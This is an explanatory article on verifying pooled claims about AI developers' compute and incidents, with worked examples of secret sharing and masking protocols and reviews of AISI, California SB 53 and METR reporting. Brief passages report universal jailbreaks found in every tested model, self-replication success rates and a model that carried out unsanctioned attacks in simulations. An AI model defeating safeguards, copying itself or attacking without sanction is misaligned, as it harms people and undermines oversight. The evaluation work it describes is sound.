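# Pooled verified claims about several AI developers: what a group total or a group yes-or-no can show without naming anyone

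## What is a pooled claim about several AI developers, and who would want one?

A pooled claim is a verified statement about a group of AI developers that gives no figure for any one of them. An example is "The five largest developers together used 100 units of computing power last quarter", if somebody competent has checked it. A named claim is a verified statement about one identified developer, such as "Developer A used 40 units last quarter". The verifier is whoever receives the claim and must rely on it, such as a national regulator, a treaty body or an auditor.

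The developers in question are the few companies building the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governments would like to know how fast these companies are progressing and whether they are keeping to any limits they have accepted. The companies hold most of the evidence and have commercial reasons not to share it. Pooling might help, since a company that refuses to publish its own number might let somebody add it to four others. Hardly anyone has proposed exactly this for AI. Much of what is known about how pooled figures behave comes from wage surveys, cyber-loss data, official statistics and the economics of pollution, and some of it may not apply to AI.

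The pooled figure will usually be frontier compute, the computing work used to build and run the most capable models, counted here in units per quarter. Compute is a natural choice because it comes in amounts that can be added up. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI hardware is tangible and its use easy to measure, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control. It lists mandatory reporting of training compute by cloud providers and developers among the policy options, and leakage of sensitive strategic and commercial information among the risks. A pooled claim is meant to provide some of the benefit of reporting with less of the leakage.

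### Four kinds of statement

Suppose five developers, A, B, C, D and E, use 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 units of compute a quarter, for a total of 100. They have all agreed that no single developer should use more than 30. The developers and the numbers are made up.

A verifier could receive four different pooled claims about this group:

| Form of claim | What the verifier learns in the example |
|---|---|
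| A total | The group used 100 units |
| A total compared with a limit | The group stayed under its limit (here 150, five times 30) |
| Did any developer cross the line? | Yes |
| A count of those that did | One |

All four statements are true of the same quarter, but they leave quite different impressions. A verifier who sees only that the group stayed under 150 would think all was well, although A is a third over its allowance. The other four developers' unused allowances add up to several times A's excess. Checking the total makes sense if the worry is how much compute the whole industry uses. It is a poor way to check whether each developer is keeping its promise, for which the verifier needs the yes-or-no answer or the count.

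### Why developers resist being named

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided a recent example of what a developer will and won't let outsiders see. In 2026 the company invited METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's task was to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the material it had, which includes training metrics, the training compute spent in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

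METR published its findings on November 5. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic would have reason to withhold that analysis, because a rival that learned what was slowing Anthropic down, or what turned out not to be, would have a better idea of where to spend its own money.

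So the public got a conclusion about a named company and had to take much of the reasoning on trust. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR itself wrote that readers were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text, Anthropic declined in a letter of December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day, granting that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of print but not for keeping them from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

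Instead of pooling, developers could do as Byrne requests and give the verifier named figures to keep secret. Where developers trust the verifier, this is simpler and the verifier learns more, but some verifiers are hard to trust. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that states fear other states will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear losing the insights behind their competitive advantage. An American developer might show its numbers to an American regulator in confidence, but it would be much less willing to show them to a treaty body with Chinese inspectors. A Chinese developer would be just as reluctant if the inspectors were American.

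Developers themselves may be the hardest verifiers to satisfy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to "pace the frontier", meaning slow down together. Any company that joins such an arrangement will want to know whether the others are slowing down too, because if they aren't, it is giving away its lead. Harack argues more generally that industry-wide safety rules need robust evidence of compliance, so that nobody gains an edge by breaking them in secret. But most of the evidence that would reassure competitors would also help them compete. A pooled claim would let each developer learn whether the group was keeping to the deal without showing the others its own records, which is probably the strongest reason to want one.

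Developers also have a less flattering reason to dislike named claims, because a named developer can be caught being vague or misleading. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

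That episode is relevant to pooled claims because two of the four forms report only which side of a threshold somebody is on. Developers at 29 units and at 3 units both count as under 30. If the threshold matters because something bad happens near it, the verifier would want to know that a developer is at 29, and a "no" won't reveal that.

Pooling could not have rescued the METR assessment, because much of what METR relied on, such as interviews with researchers, can't be added up. Even the measured acceleration would be awkward to pool. Brinsa reports that METR's main benchmark analysis gave about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If five companies each made those choices differently, the average of their results would mean very little. Pooling suits quantities that every developer counts in the same way.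 Compute is a reasonable candidate, as long as auditors can check each developer's count before it enters the total.

### The case for named figures

Two months before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposes that AI companies measure how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how they allocate their compute. It includes a snapshot of all three from inside Anthropic. The figure that made headlines was that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

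The company argued that everyone should try to shrink the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, adds that the company described its methods in detail so that other labs could take the same measurements. The argument is a good one, because if all five developers in the example published their compute, anyone could see that A was over the line and check whether it came back down the next quarter. They could also add up the figures to get the total, whereas a published total isn't supposed to reveal each developer's figure.

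Anthropic also called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and thought it might be a critical lever in a future effort to slow down. This supports named compute figures as much as pooled ones, because naming the developer doesn't make a figure harder to check.

The September publication shows that at least one developer will voluntarily publish some figures under its own name, so pooling is not the only way to get numbers from these companies. But Anthropic chose which figures to release, and in November it struck out the evidence it thought would help its rivals. These decisions are consistent, since a company may not mind people knowing that AI leads about a quarter of its research but mind very much if they know how it got there. There was also no agreed limit that the 26 percent could exceed. Developer A might be happy to publish its 40 units when there is no limit,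 but much more reluctant once the limit is 30.

The September numbers were not yet named claims in the full sense either, because the company was reporting on itself. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor metrics like these, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If they confirm the numbers, those will be named claims. METR's "about twice as fast" already is one, despite the redactions. Outside evaluators have also covered several companies in a single document. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example.

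### Input privacy and output privacy

Input privacy protects the figures while somebody computes the result. In the example, the computation produces the total of 100 without anyone, including the verifier, seeing the 40, 25, 20, 10 or 5. Cryptographers have worked on this for decades. In the basic arrangement Harack describes, one party runs an agreed piece of code on its private data, and the other party can be certain that the right code ran on the right data while seeing only the result. He contrasts this with human inspectors, who remember what they have seen, whereas both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it keeps nothing it doesn't need. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated a version of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using private data from more than one organization.

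Output privacy is protection against someone working out the individual figures from the published result. Suppose only A and B take part, and the computation gives their total as 65 units without showing anyone else's input to either of them. B can subtract its own 25 units and learn that A used 40. Better cryptography would not prevent this, because the computation already kept the inputs private and B learned A's figure from the total that both had agreed to publish. The only remedies are to publish something less exact, publish less often, or have more developers in the pool. People who promise that a system "reveals only the result" are promising input privacy, so it is worth asking them how much others can infer from the result.

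### What pooling costs

The first drawback of a pooled claim is that it doesn't identify who broke the agreement. If the verifier in the example asks whether any developer crossed the line, it learns only that at least one did, whereas a named claim would have identified A. The verifier therefore can't fine A. It can either treat all five developers as suspects, which is hard on E with its 5 units, or do nothing, which benefits A.

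The second drawback is that a total for a small group can reveal a lot about its members. A total for a thousand firms reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but far fewer firms develop frontier AI. Outsiders can also draw on other information. Sastry and colleagues list using public information about compute to estimate what different actors can do as one policy option. If someone uses such information to estimate that B, C, D and E account for about 60 units between them, they can subtract that from the published total of 100 and put A at about 40, which is over the line.

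## Which pooled statements about AI developers are already made?

Nobody appears to publish a verified compute total for a group of AI developers, but other statements about developers as a group exist. A British government institute published some in December 2025, METR did in 2026, and California's emergency office is due to give the state legislature its first on January 1, 2027. All three bodies see the individual data and publish only a summary, so each developer has to trust them with its secrets.

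### Test results without names

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced AI models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on research on more than 30 systems, gave the public its first overview of the results. Before that, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with the AI companies. AISI did not label the models or developers in the report, and wrote that it wanted to illustrate trends rather than compare particular ones.

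One of the trends concerns self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers. AISI tested models on simplified versions of the tasks this would require, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The two-model figure is a count, one of the four forms a pooled claim can take, but it counts models instead of developers, so both models could have come from the same company.

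AISI also tried to get past the safeguards that stop models from helping with dangerous requests. In every system it tested, it found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats these safeguards across a wide range of requests. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, while experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack for another model released six months later.

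For the jailbreak result, AISI gave a separate figure for each of the two models and removed the names, rather than pooling the figures. This protects a company less than a total does. AISI's charts also plot results by model release date, so a reader who knows when each company released its models could try to match results to companies.

The missing names matter a lot to readers who don't manage that. A company choosing between the two models would want to know which one an expert could break in 10 minutes. Readers also can't tell whether both models came from one developer, which would mean that this developer had improved, or from two, in which case one may simply have been more careful than the other. AISI warned that progress on safeguards can look fast or slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures, so readers have to trust that the institute picked a fair pair.

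The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also says that protection "still varies across companies" without naming any. The developer with the weaker safeguards therefore faced little public pressure to fix them. It may have faced some in private, since the people best placed to act may have had the names. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says AISI's findings feed into its regular dealings with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts.

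AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, but its website listed no second edition as of November 25, 2026. The first edition's figures are now out of date. It estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shortened that estimate to 4.7 months and named the models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, a comparison that the Trends Report was designed to avoid.

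AISI then published more results that named models. In July it reported that two open-weight models (models anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Trends Report had given a similar gap of four to eight months between open and closed models in general, but only the July comparison would help someone worried about what people might do with GLM-5.2 in particular. AISI also names models when the results are unfavorable. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

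AISI had already published named evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before the Trends Report, so its named evaluations don't show that it tried pooling and gave it up. The Trends Report was one anonymized publication among many that named models, and AISI presumably thought that a general audience needed the trend more than a ranking.

### California's incident reports

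California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). One example is a loss of control over a model that injures somebody. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A report to Cal OES must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and disclose whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

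Large developers also have to send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They send these every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, and they submit both the summaries and the incident reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If a large developer fails to report an incident, the state's Attorney General can sue it for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for a company of this size. The state collects the reports under the developers' names, so it can tell which developer to penalize.

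The public doesn't see those reports, because the Act exempts them from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Every year, starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The annual report may not include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

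This report goes to the Legislature and the Governor. Cal OES posts its reports to the Legislature online, so anyone will probably be able to read it. In August 2026, the register of required reports, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed the due date but no filing, and Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed no filing either.

Suppose the first report gives a total of three incidents. Developer A might have had all three, or A, B and C might have had one each. A legislator would want to know which, because in the first case A needs close scrutiny, while in the second the rules for all developers may be too loose. The Act doesn't specify how much detail the office should give. More detail would help the legislator but would also make it easier to guess which company had the incidents.

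A low number would also be hard to interpret. There may have been few incidents, developers may have failed to notice or report them, or the office may not have reviewed them yet. The trade-secret exclusion adds to the doubt, because the Act doesn't require Cal OES to say when it has left something out. METR at least kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its assessment, and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

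California's total could also omit incidents that developers report only to the federal government. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule as an acceptable substitute for California's, and a developer can then choose to follow that rule instead. The federal rule must be at least roughly as strict, but it need not require anyone to notify California.

Other states may soon face the same choices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It also argues that California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That should probably come first, since an anonymized summary can include only what was reported.

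### METR's industry-wide assessments

In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, METR set a goal of regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" poses a significant near-term risk from loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. METR planned to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. It would start from tests of the most advanced models, evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation and information it requested from the companies.

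The pilot led to the *Frontier Risk Report*, in which four companies took part. According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the report, each company gave METR technical access to its models and let it review non-public information about what the models could do and how the company controlled them. METR then wrote a private report on each company and a public report of more than 300 pages that summarized its findings across all four. Readers can't see the private reports, so when a finding covers the four companies together, they can't tell how much each contributed to it.

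One careless company can cause a disaster however careful the others are, so an industry-wide assessment of this kind has to be closer to a yes-or-no answer on whether any developer crossed the threshold than to a total. It also covers only the companies that agreed to take part. A reckless developer has good reason to stay out, and the public would learn nothing about that developer from a reassuring verdict on four volunteers.

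METR's current proposals to companies each concern a single developer. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR offers to analyze a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could get away with serious harm, or how much AI is speeding up its research. The November assessment of Anthropic covered the last of these. METR may well assess the industry as a whole again, but it would still have to use evidence about individual companies.

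### Trusting the intermediary

AISI, Cal OES and METR all act as trusted intermediaries. Each sees what individual developers have handed over or what its own tests have found, and decides how much to pass on. Anthropic counts "compute or training information" among the things too commercially sensitive to publish, but gives outside evaluators deep access to its information (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). So at least one developer already shows an outsider the sort of figure that a pooled compute claim would need.

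*How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the precautions METR takes as an intermediary, including six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames for unreleased models. Staff are supposed to say "playful-panda" even when both people in the conversation know which model they mean. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model produced, and new staff practise deflecting questions in mock interrogations. METR's list of easy mistakes includes confirming that it does *not* have access to something. If METR denied having access to one company's model but refused to comment on another's, a listener could infer that it had access to the second.

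But an organization that holds secrets from four competing companies is an attractive target, and each company has to rely on security it doesn't control. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that spring. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run publicly available models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

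Every developer in the pool also has to accept the intermediary. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses their models extensively for free, and it lists the UK's AISI among its funders. A Chinese company might object to that British connection, and it would be unlikely to prefer sending its figures to an emergency office in California.

### What cryptography would add

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of several private numbers but not the numbers themselves. None of the three bodies uses it to produce its summaries, and it wouldn't help with most of what they do.

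AISI tests the models itself, so it already knows the individual results and doesn't need secure aggregation to combine them. It could use secure aggregation only for figures that companies hold and won't show it, such as how many jailbreaks they have detected among their customers.

Cal OES could easily collect its annual count through secure aggregation, but it would then have only the count. If it knew only that three incidents had happened somewhere in the industry, it couldn't investigate any of them, and the Attorney General couldn't fine anyone for reporting late. Secure aggregation might be more useful for near-misses that fall short of the legal definition. Companies have no duty to report these, but they might be willing to count them if nobody could see whose they were. Secure aggregation could also combine the totals of several states without the states exchanging their files.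 Somebody would have to deal with double counting, because a developer might report the same incident in California and New York, and nobody could spot the duplicate from the sum.

METR could add up some of the numbers behind an industry-wide assessment, such as how often the companies' AI agents did something unauthorized in a given quarter. But it currently proposes to study those incidents and to ask whether training has suppressed evidence of worse ones, which it couldn't do with only a total.

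Cryptography is more useful where no intermediary can get the figures. In 2025, METR evaluated models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, without either company's involvement. Few, if any, institutions seem likely to get compute figures from both Anthropic and DeepSeek. Secure aggregation would let the companies produce a total without such an intermediary, although somebody would still have to check that each company had entered its true figure.

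## How can a total be computed without anyone seeing the parts?

The simplest way to add up secret numbers needs no computer. In Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, computer scientist Mayank Varia explains it with the example of ten people standing in a circle who want to know their average salary. The five developers in the running example could total their compute the same way. A picks a random number that only it knows, say 700, adds its own 40 units and tells B the result, 740. B adds 25 and passes 765 to C, C passes 785 to D, D passes 795 to E, and E passes 800 back to A. A subtracts 700 and announces that the group used 100 units.

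Nobody has told anybody else their figure, but A and C could easily find out B's by comparing numbers. A told B 740 and C heard 765 from B, so B used 25. Varia offers the circle only as a simplified illustration. The methods people use in practice are harder to break, though they still consist mostly of addition.

### Splitting each figure into shares

In additive secret sharing, each developer splits its figure into random pieces, called shares, that add up to the figure, and sends each share to a different server. A server would need all the shares to work out the figure.

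The arithmetic wraps around like a clock. In the example below it wraps at 1,000 (mathematicians say "modulo 1,000"), so 999 plus 1 makes 0 and only the last three digits of any sum count. Real systems wrap at a much larger number. *ORQ* (Baum and Buxbaum, 2025), a system for analyzing private data, uses a power of two. The wrapping number has to be bigger than any total the group could reach, or different totals could look the same. When wrapping at 1,000, for example, a total of 1,100 would look like 100.

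Suppose three organizations run one server each. A picks two shares at random, 612 and 845, which add up to 1,457, or 457 after wrapping. It then needs a third share that brings the sum to 40. That share is 583, because 457 plus 583 is 1,040. The other developers do the same with their own figures:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 612 | 845 | 583 | 40 |
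| B | 307 | 91 | 627 | 25 |
| C | 954 | 276 | 790 | 20 |
| D | 128 | 503 | 379 | 10 |
| E | 760 | 669 | 576 | 5 |
| Sum of the column | 761 | 384 | 955 | 100 |

Each server sees only its own column, adds it up and publishes the sum. Anyone can then add 761, 384 and 955 to get 2,100, which wraps to 100.

If servers 1 and 2 secretly pool their columns, they learn that A's first two shares were 612 and 845. A used 40 units if the missing share is 583, none if it is 543, and 100 if it is 643. Every possible share is equally likely, so the two servers learn nothing about A beyond what anyone can infer from the published total. A faster computer wouldn't help, because there is no encryption to break. But all three servers together could read every figure in the table.

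A is therefore protected as long as any one of the three servers keeps its column secret. This could suit rivals very well. An American agency, a Chinese agency and a Swiss university could each run one server. American developers would be safe as long as the American agency kept its column to itself, even if the other two operators conspired, and the Chinese agency could protect Chinese developers in the same way. The developers could also run one server each instead of using outsiders.

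Su, Bangalore and colleagues note in *SCIF* that a simple protocol of this type stays secure even if all but one of the participants collude, as long as everyone follows the instructions. But it can't stop the colluding participants from subtracting their own figures from the published total.

### Masks that cancel in pairs

A group cannot always arrange three independent servers. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that uses only one. The team, mostly at Google, wanted to improve software such as phone keyboards by learning from what people type, without collecting their messages. Each phone computes an update from its owner's typing and hides it with random numbers. These cancel out when the server adds the updates together, so the server sees only the sum.

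Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it. In an example with just A, B and C, and with numbers again wrapping at 1,000, A and B agree on 317, A and C on 431, and B and C on 208. In each pair, the developer that comes earlier in the alphabet adds the mask.

- A sends 40 + 317 + 431 = 788.
- B sends 25 − 317 + 208 = −84, which wraps to 916.
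- C sends 20 − 431 − 208 = −619, which wraps to 381.

The server adds 788, 916 and 381 to get 2,085, which wraps to 85, the correct total for the three. To recover A's figure from the 788, the server would need both 317 and 431, so B and C would both have to reveal the masks they share with A. With five developers there are ten masks, and all four of the others would have to cooperate with the server to expose A's figure. Those four could work it out from the total anyway, so the masks give A about as much protection as possible.

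The developers need new masks every quarter. If A reused its masks, the server could subtract one quarter's message from the next and learn exactly how much A's compute had changed. But the developers don't have to meet each quarter to agree on the new masks. In the Google design, each pair agrees on a secret number through a standard key exchange and feeds it to a generator that produces as many random-looking numbers as they need.

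Many later researchers adopted the 2017 protocol, but the idea of using masks is older. Bonawitz and colleagues describe their protocol as quite similar to a 2011 design by Gergely Ács and Claude Castelluccia for electricity meters, and they also point to David Chaum's 1980s work on anonymous messaging. They mainly contributed a better way to handle participants that drop out partway through.

### When a participant drops out

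Suppose C agrees on its masks and then loses its connection before sending anything. The server has 788 from A and 916 from B, which add up to 704 after wrapping, although A and B used only 65 units. The sum is wrong because it still includes the masks that A and B share with C. A and B could tell the server those two masks, 431 and 208, so that it can subtract their total, 639, from 704 and get 65.

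But C may only have been slow. If its message of 381 arrives a minute later, the server can add the 639 it has just obtained, get 1,020, and calculate that C used 20 units. A dishonest server could do this on purpose by falsely reporting that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues solved the problem by adding a second, private mask that each participant picks for itself. Before sending its figure, every participant gives the others encrypted shares of the secrets behind its masks, and an agreed number of participants must cooperate to recover a secret. The server can then ask them to help remove a participant's pairwise masks if it has dropped out, or its private mask if it is still present. Honest participants never help with both for the same participant, so a figure that arrives late stays hidden. In the version that guards against a cheating server, the participants also sign a list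 of who is still present, which stops the server from telling some of them that a participant has dropped out and others that it hasn't.

Participants who can rebuild a missing member's masks can also misuse them, so tolerating more drop-outs means withstanding fewer colluders. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), when everybody follows the instructions in the 2017 design, the number of participants minus the number that may drop out must be greater than the number that may collude. Five developers who want to survive two drop-outs can therefore withstand only two colluders. If the server may also cheat and collude with participants, Bonawitz and colleagues recommend a setting that withstands collusion by fewer than a third of the participants. For a group of five, that means one colluder and one drop-out.

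A handful of AI companies could probably skip the steps for handling dropouts. Phones often lose their signal, but a large company can reliably send one number every three months. *FederBoost* (2020), a design for large organizations, assumes that nobody drops out and is much simpler as a result. If a developer did drop out, the rest could discard their masks and start again. A developer with something to hide could block the total by leaving, but everyone would find out who had left because the server can identify whose messages have arrived.

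With secret sharing, the developers can go offline once they have sent their shares, but every server must keep running until it publishes its sum. In the earlier example, if server 3 crashes before publishing its sum, the published sums of 761 and 384 are useless. Su and colleagues point out that Prio, a system of this kind that Apple, Google and Mozilla have used, loses all the data if even one of its servers crashes.

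### Snoops and cheats

Cryptographers call a participant "honest but curious", or semi-honest, if it follows the instructions but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious participant may do anything, including lie. Most of the guarantees above protect only against curious participants. Server 3 can't learn A's figure by lying, but it can falsify the total. If it publishes 935 instead of 955, the group's total falls from 100 units to 80, and nobody will notice, because 935 looks just as random as 955. That is a serious problem if whoever runs server 3 wants the developers to look good.

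Giving copies of each share to several servers can protect the total when a server lies or crashes. Su and colleagues use a scheme that, with four servers, would split each figure into four shares and give each share to three of the servers. If one server lies about a sum, the two others holding the same shares outvote it. If one crashes, the other three still hold every share. The system works as long as fewer than a third of the servers are malicious, so a group of four can tolerate one. But any two of the four could combine their shares and read every developer's figure, whereas in the plain version with three servers, all three had to collude.

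Baum and Buxbaum's four-server version also withstands one malicious server, but when the honest servers detect cheating, they stop the computation instead of outvoting the malicious server. That would usually be good enough for a quarterly compute total, since the developers could replace the server and rerun the computation the following week.

Lying developers are harder to deal with. If A enters 10 units instead of 40, the total will be 30 too low even if every server follows the protocol. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that a participant could, for example, double its real values without anyone noticing. Range checks catch absurd entries, but 10 is plausible, so only checking A's records would reveal the lie.

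### What it costs

Addition is fast because each server adds up its own column and doesn't need to exchange messages with the others until the end. Multi-party computation, the wider family of methods for computing on private data, has a reputation for being slow, which it deserves for complicated jobs. To multiply two hidden numbers or find out which is larger, the servers have to send messages back and forth, and the delays accumulate.

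Bonawitz and colleagues timed their protocol with 500 participants in data centers far apart, each holding a list of 100,000 numbers. Each participant took about 13 seconds and sent and received less than a megabyte. In a separate simulation with 500 participants, the server's work took 2 seconds when everybody stayed and 62 seconds when a tenth dropped out. Five developers adding one number each would have one ten-millionth as many numbers to process as in the timed test, so a laptop could do the job, and legal work would cost the developers far more than the computing.

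### The Boston wage surveys

Boston has used a method like this for about a decade, with employers instead of AI developers. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, wanted to measure how much less women earn than men. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that no third party was willing at first to risk receiving the raw salary data. Their team at Boston University therefore built a system that didn't require anyone to receive it.

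An employer enters its total pay by gender, ethnicity and type of job into a spreadsheet-like form on a web page. The software then uses a method called secret sharing with two servers. It adds a huge random number to each total and sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to the council. The random numbers are encrypted so that the university can't read them on the way. The university adds up the disguised totals, the council adds up the random numbers, and the difference between the two sums is the true total for all the employers.

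The system is safe if both organizations follow the instructions and don't collude. Lapets and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable when neither has an incentive to cheat, for instance because both want the project to succeed. The assumption is probably reasonable in Boston, even though the university now houses the council. Anthropic and DeepSeek would surely want the two halves of their secrets held by organizations that are less closely connected.

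The Boston Women’s Workforce Council's survey covered 69 companies and 112,600 employees in 2016, 114 companies and about 166,000 employees in 2017, and 134 companies and 156,000 employees in 2021, according to the council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. The most recent round covered 101 organizations and 125,000 employees, about 11 percent of the area's workforce, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Participation is voluntary. Wojtanik's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* reports that more than 250 employers had signed the council's compact by 2023, so well under half of the signatories seem to have contributed to the latest figures.

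These changes in membership make the results harder to interpret. The gap in base pay fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, while the number of employee records fell by about a quarter. Some of the improvement may reflect which employers took part. The organizers can't check this later unless they planned a separate total for employers that took part both times. A compute total would have the same problem. If E left the pool, the total would drop by 5 units, which would look like a cut.

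Mistakes are also hard to correct. If an employer enters a figure in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, nobody can look through the entries to find the wrong one, and Lapets and colleagues say that recovery is often impossible. They had a milder problem in 2018, when the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce used a version of the software to add up what companies spent with minority-owned businesses. One participant got an error because the system accepted no number above about 4.3 billion, but the team was able to recover. Only nine companies took part, so the software has already worked for a group not much bigger than the frontier AI industry.

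The Boston employers had little reason to lie, since the council uses the results to encourage them and doesn't penalize anyone. So the surveys are good evidence that competing companies will hand over sensitive figures in this form, but weak evidence about what they would do if the total could get them into trouble.

### The statewide version

The Frances Perkins Workplace Equity Act, a 2024 Massachusetts law, extended the effort to the whole state. Employers with at least 100 workers must send the state a copy of the workforce report they already file with the federal government. The Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report & Dashboard* (2025) drew on 3,014 forms from private employers, covering more than 816,000 employees, or about 40 percent of the state's private workforce. These forms give workers' race, sex and type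 of job but not their pay, because the federal government had stopped collecting pay data. So the statewide program has not yet measured a private-sector wage gap.

The same university team does the analysis, but the design is very different. According to the methods appendix of the *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development, 2026), employers submit readable PDF files, some of them handwritten. The team keeps these in a locked room, on computers that have never been connected to the internet. Software reads the numbers off the forms, and staff correct the larger errors by hand. The team uses multi-party computation only for the analysis that follows, then adds a little random noise to the published counts. The computation runs on ORQ, which the university lab CASPLab helped build. CASPLab (2025) calls the state report ORQ's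 first pilot use.

People can therefore see each employer's form before the cryptography begins, unlike in the Boston surveys. The state's arrangement is closer to using a trusted accountant with excellent security, and it lets the team check the forms. In 2026 the team received 2,294 private-sector submissions, discarded those that were illegible or didn't cover Massachusetts workers, looked for duplicates and ended up with 1,526 usable forms. It could not have done this if every form had arrived as a random number.

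### A sealed chip or an accountant instead

Some processors contain a hardware enclave, an area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Developers could encrypt their figures so that only the enclave could read them, and it would add them up and release the total. Baum and Buxbaum judge that enclaves are the fastest way to compute on private data but carry the greatest risks. All the figures sit in one place in readable form, so a single flaw in the chip could expose all of them. American and Chinese developers would also have to agree on a manufacturer they both trusted. The extra speed would hardly matter for a sum this small, but it might if the developers wanted to analyze millions of raw usage records.

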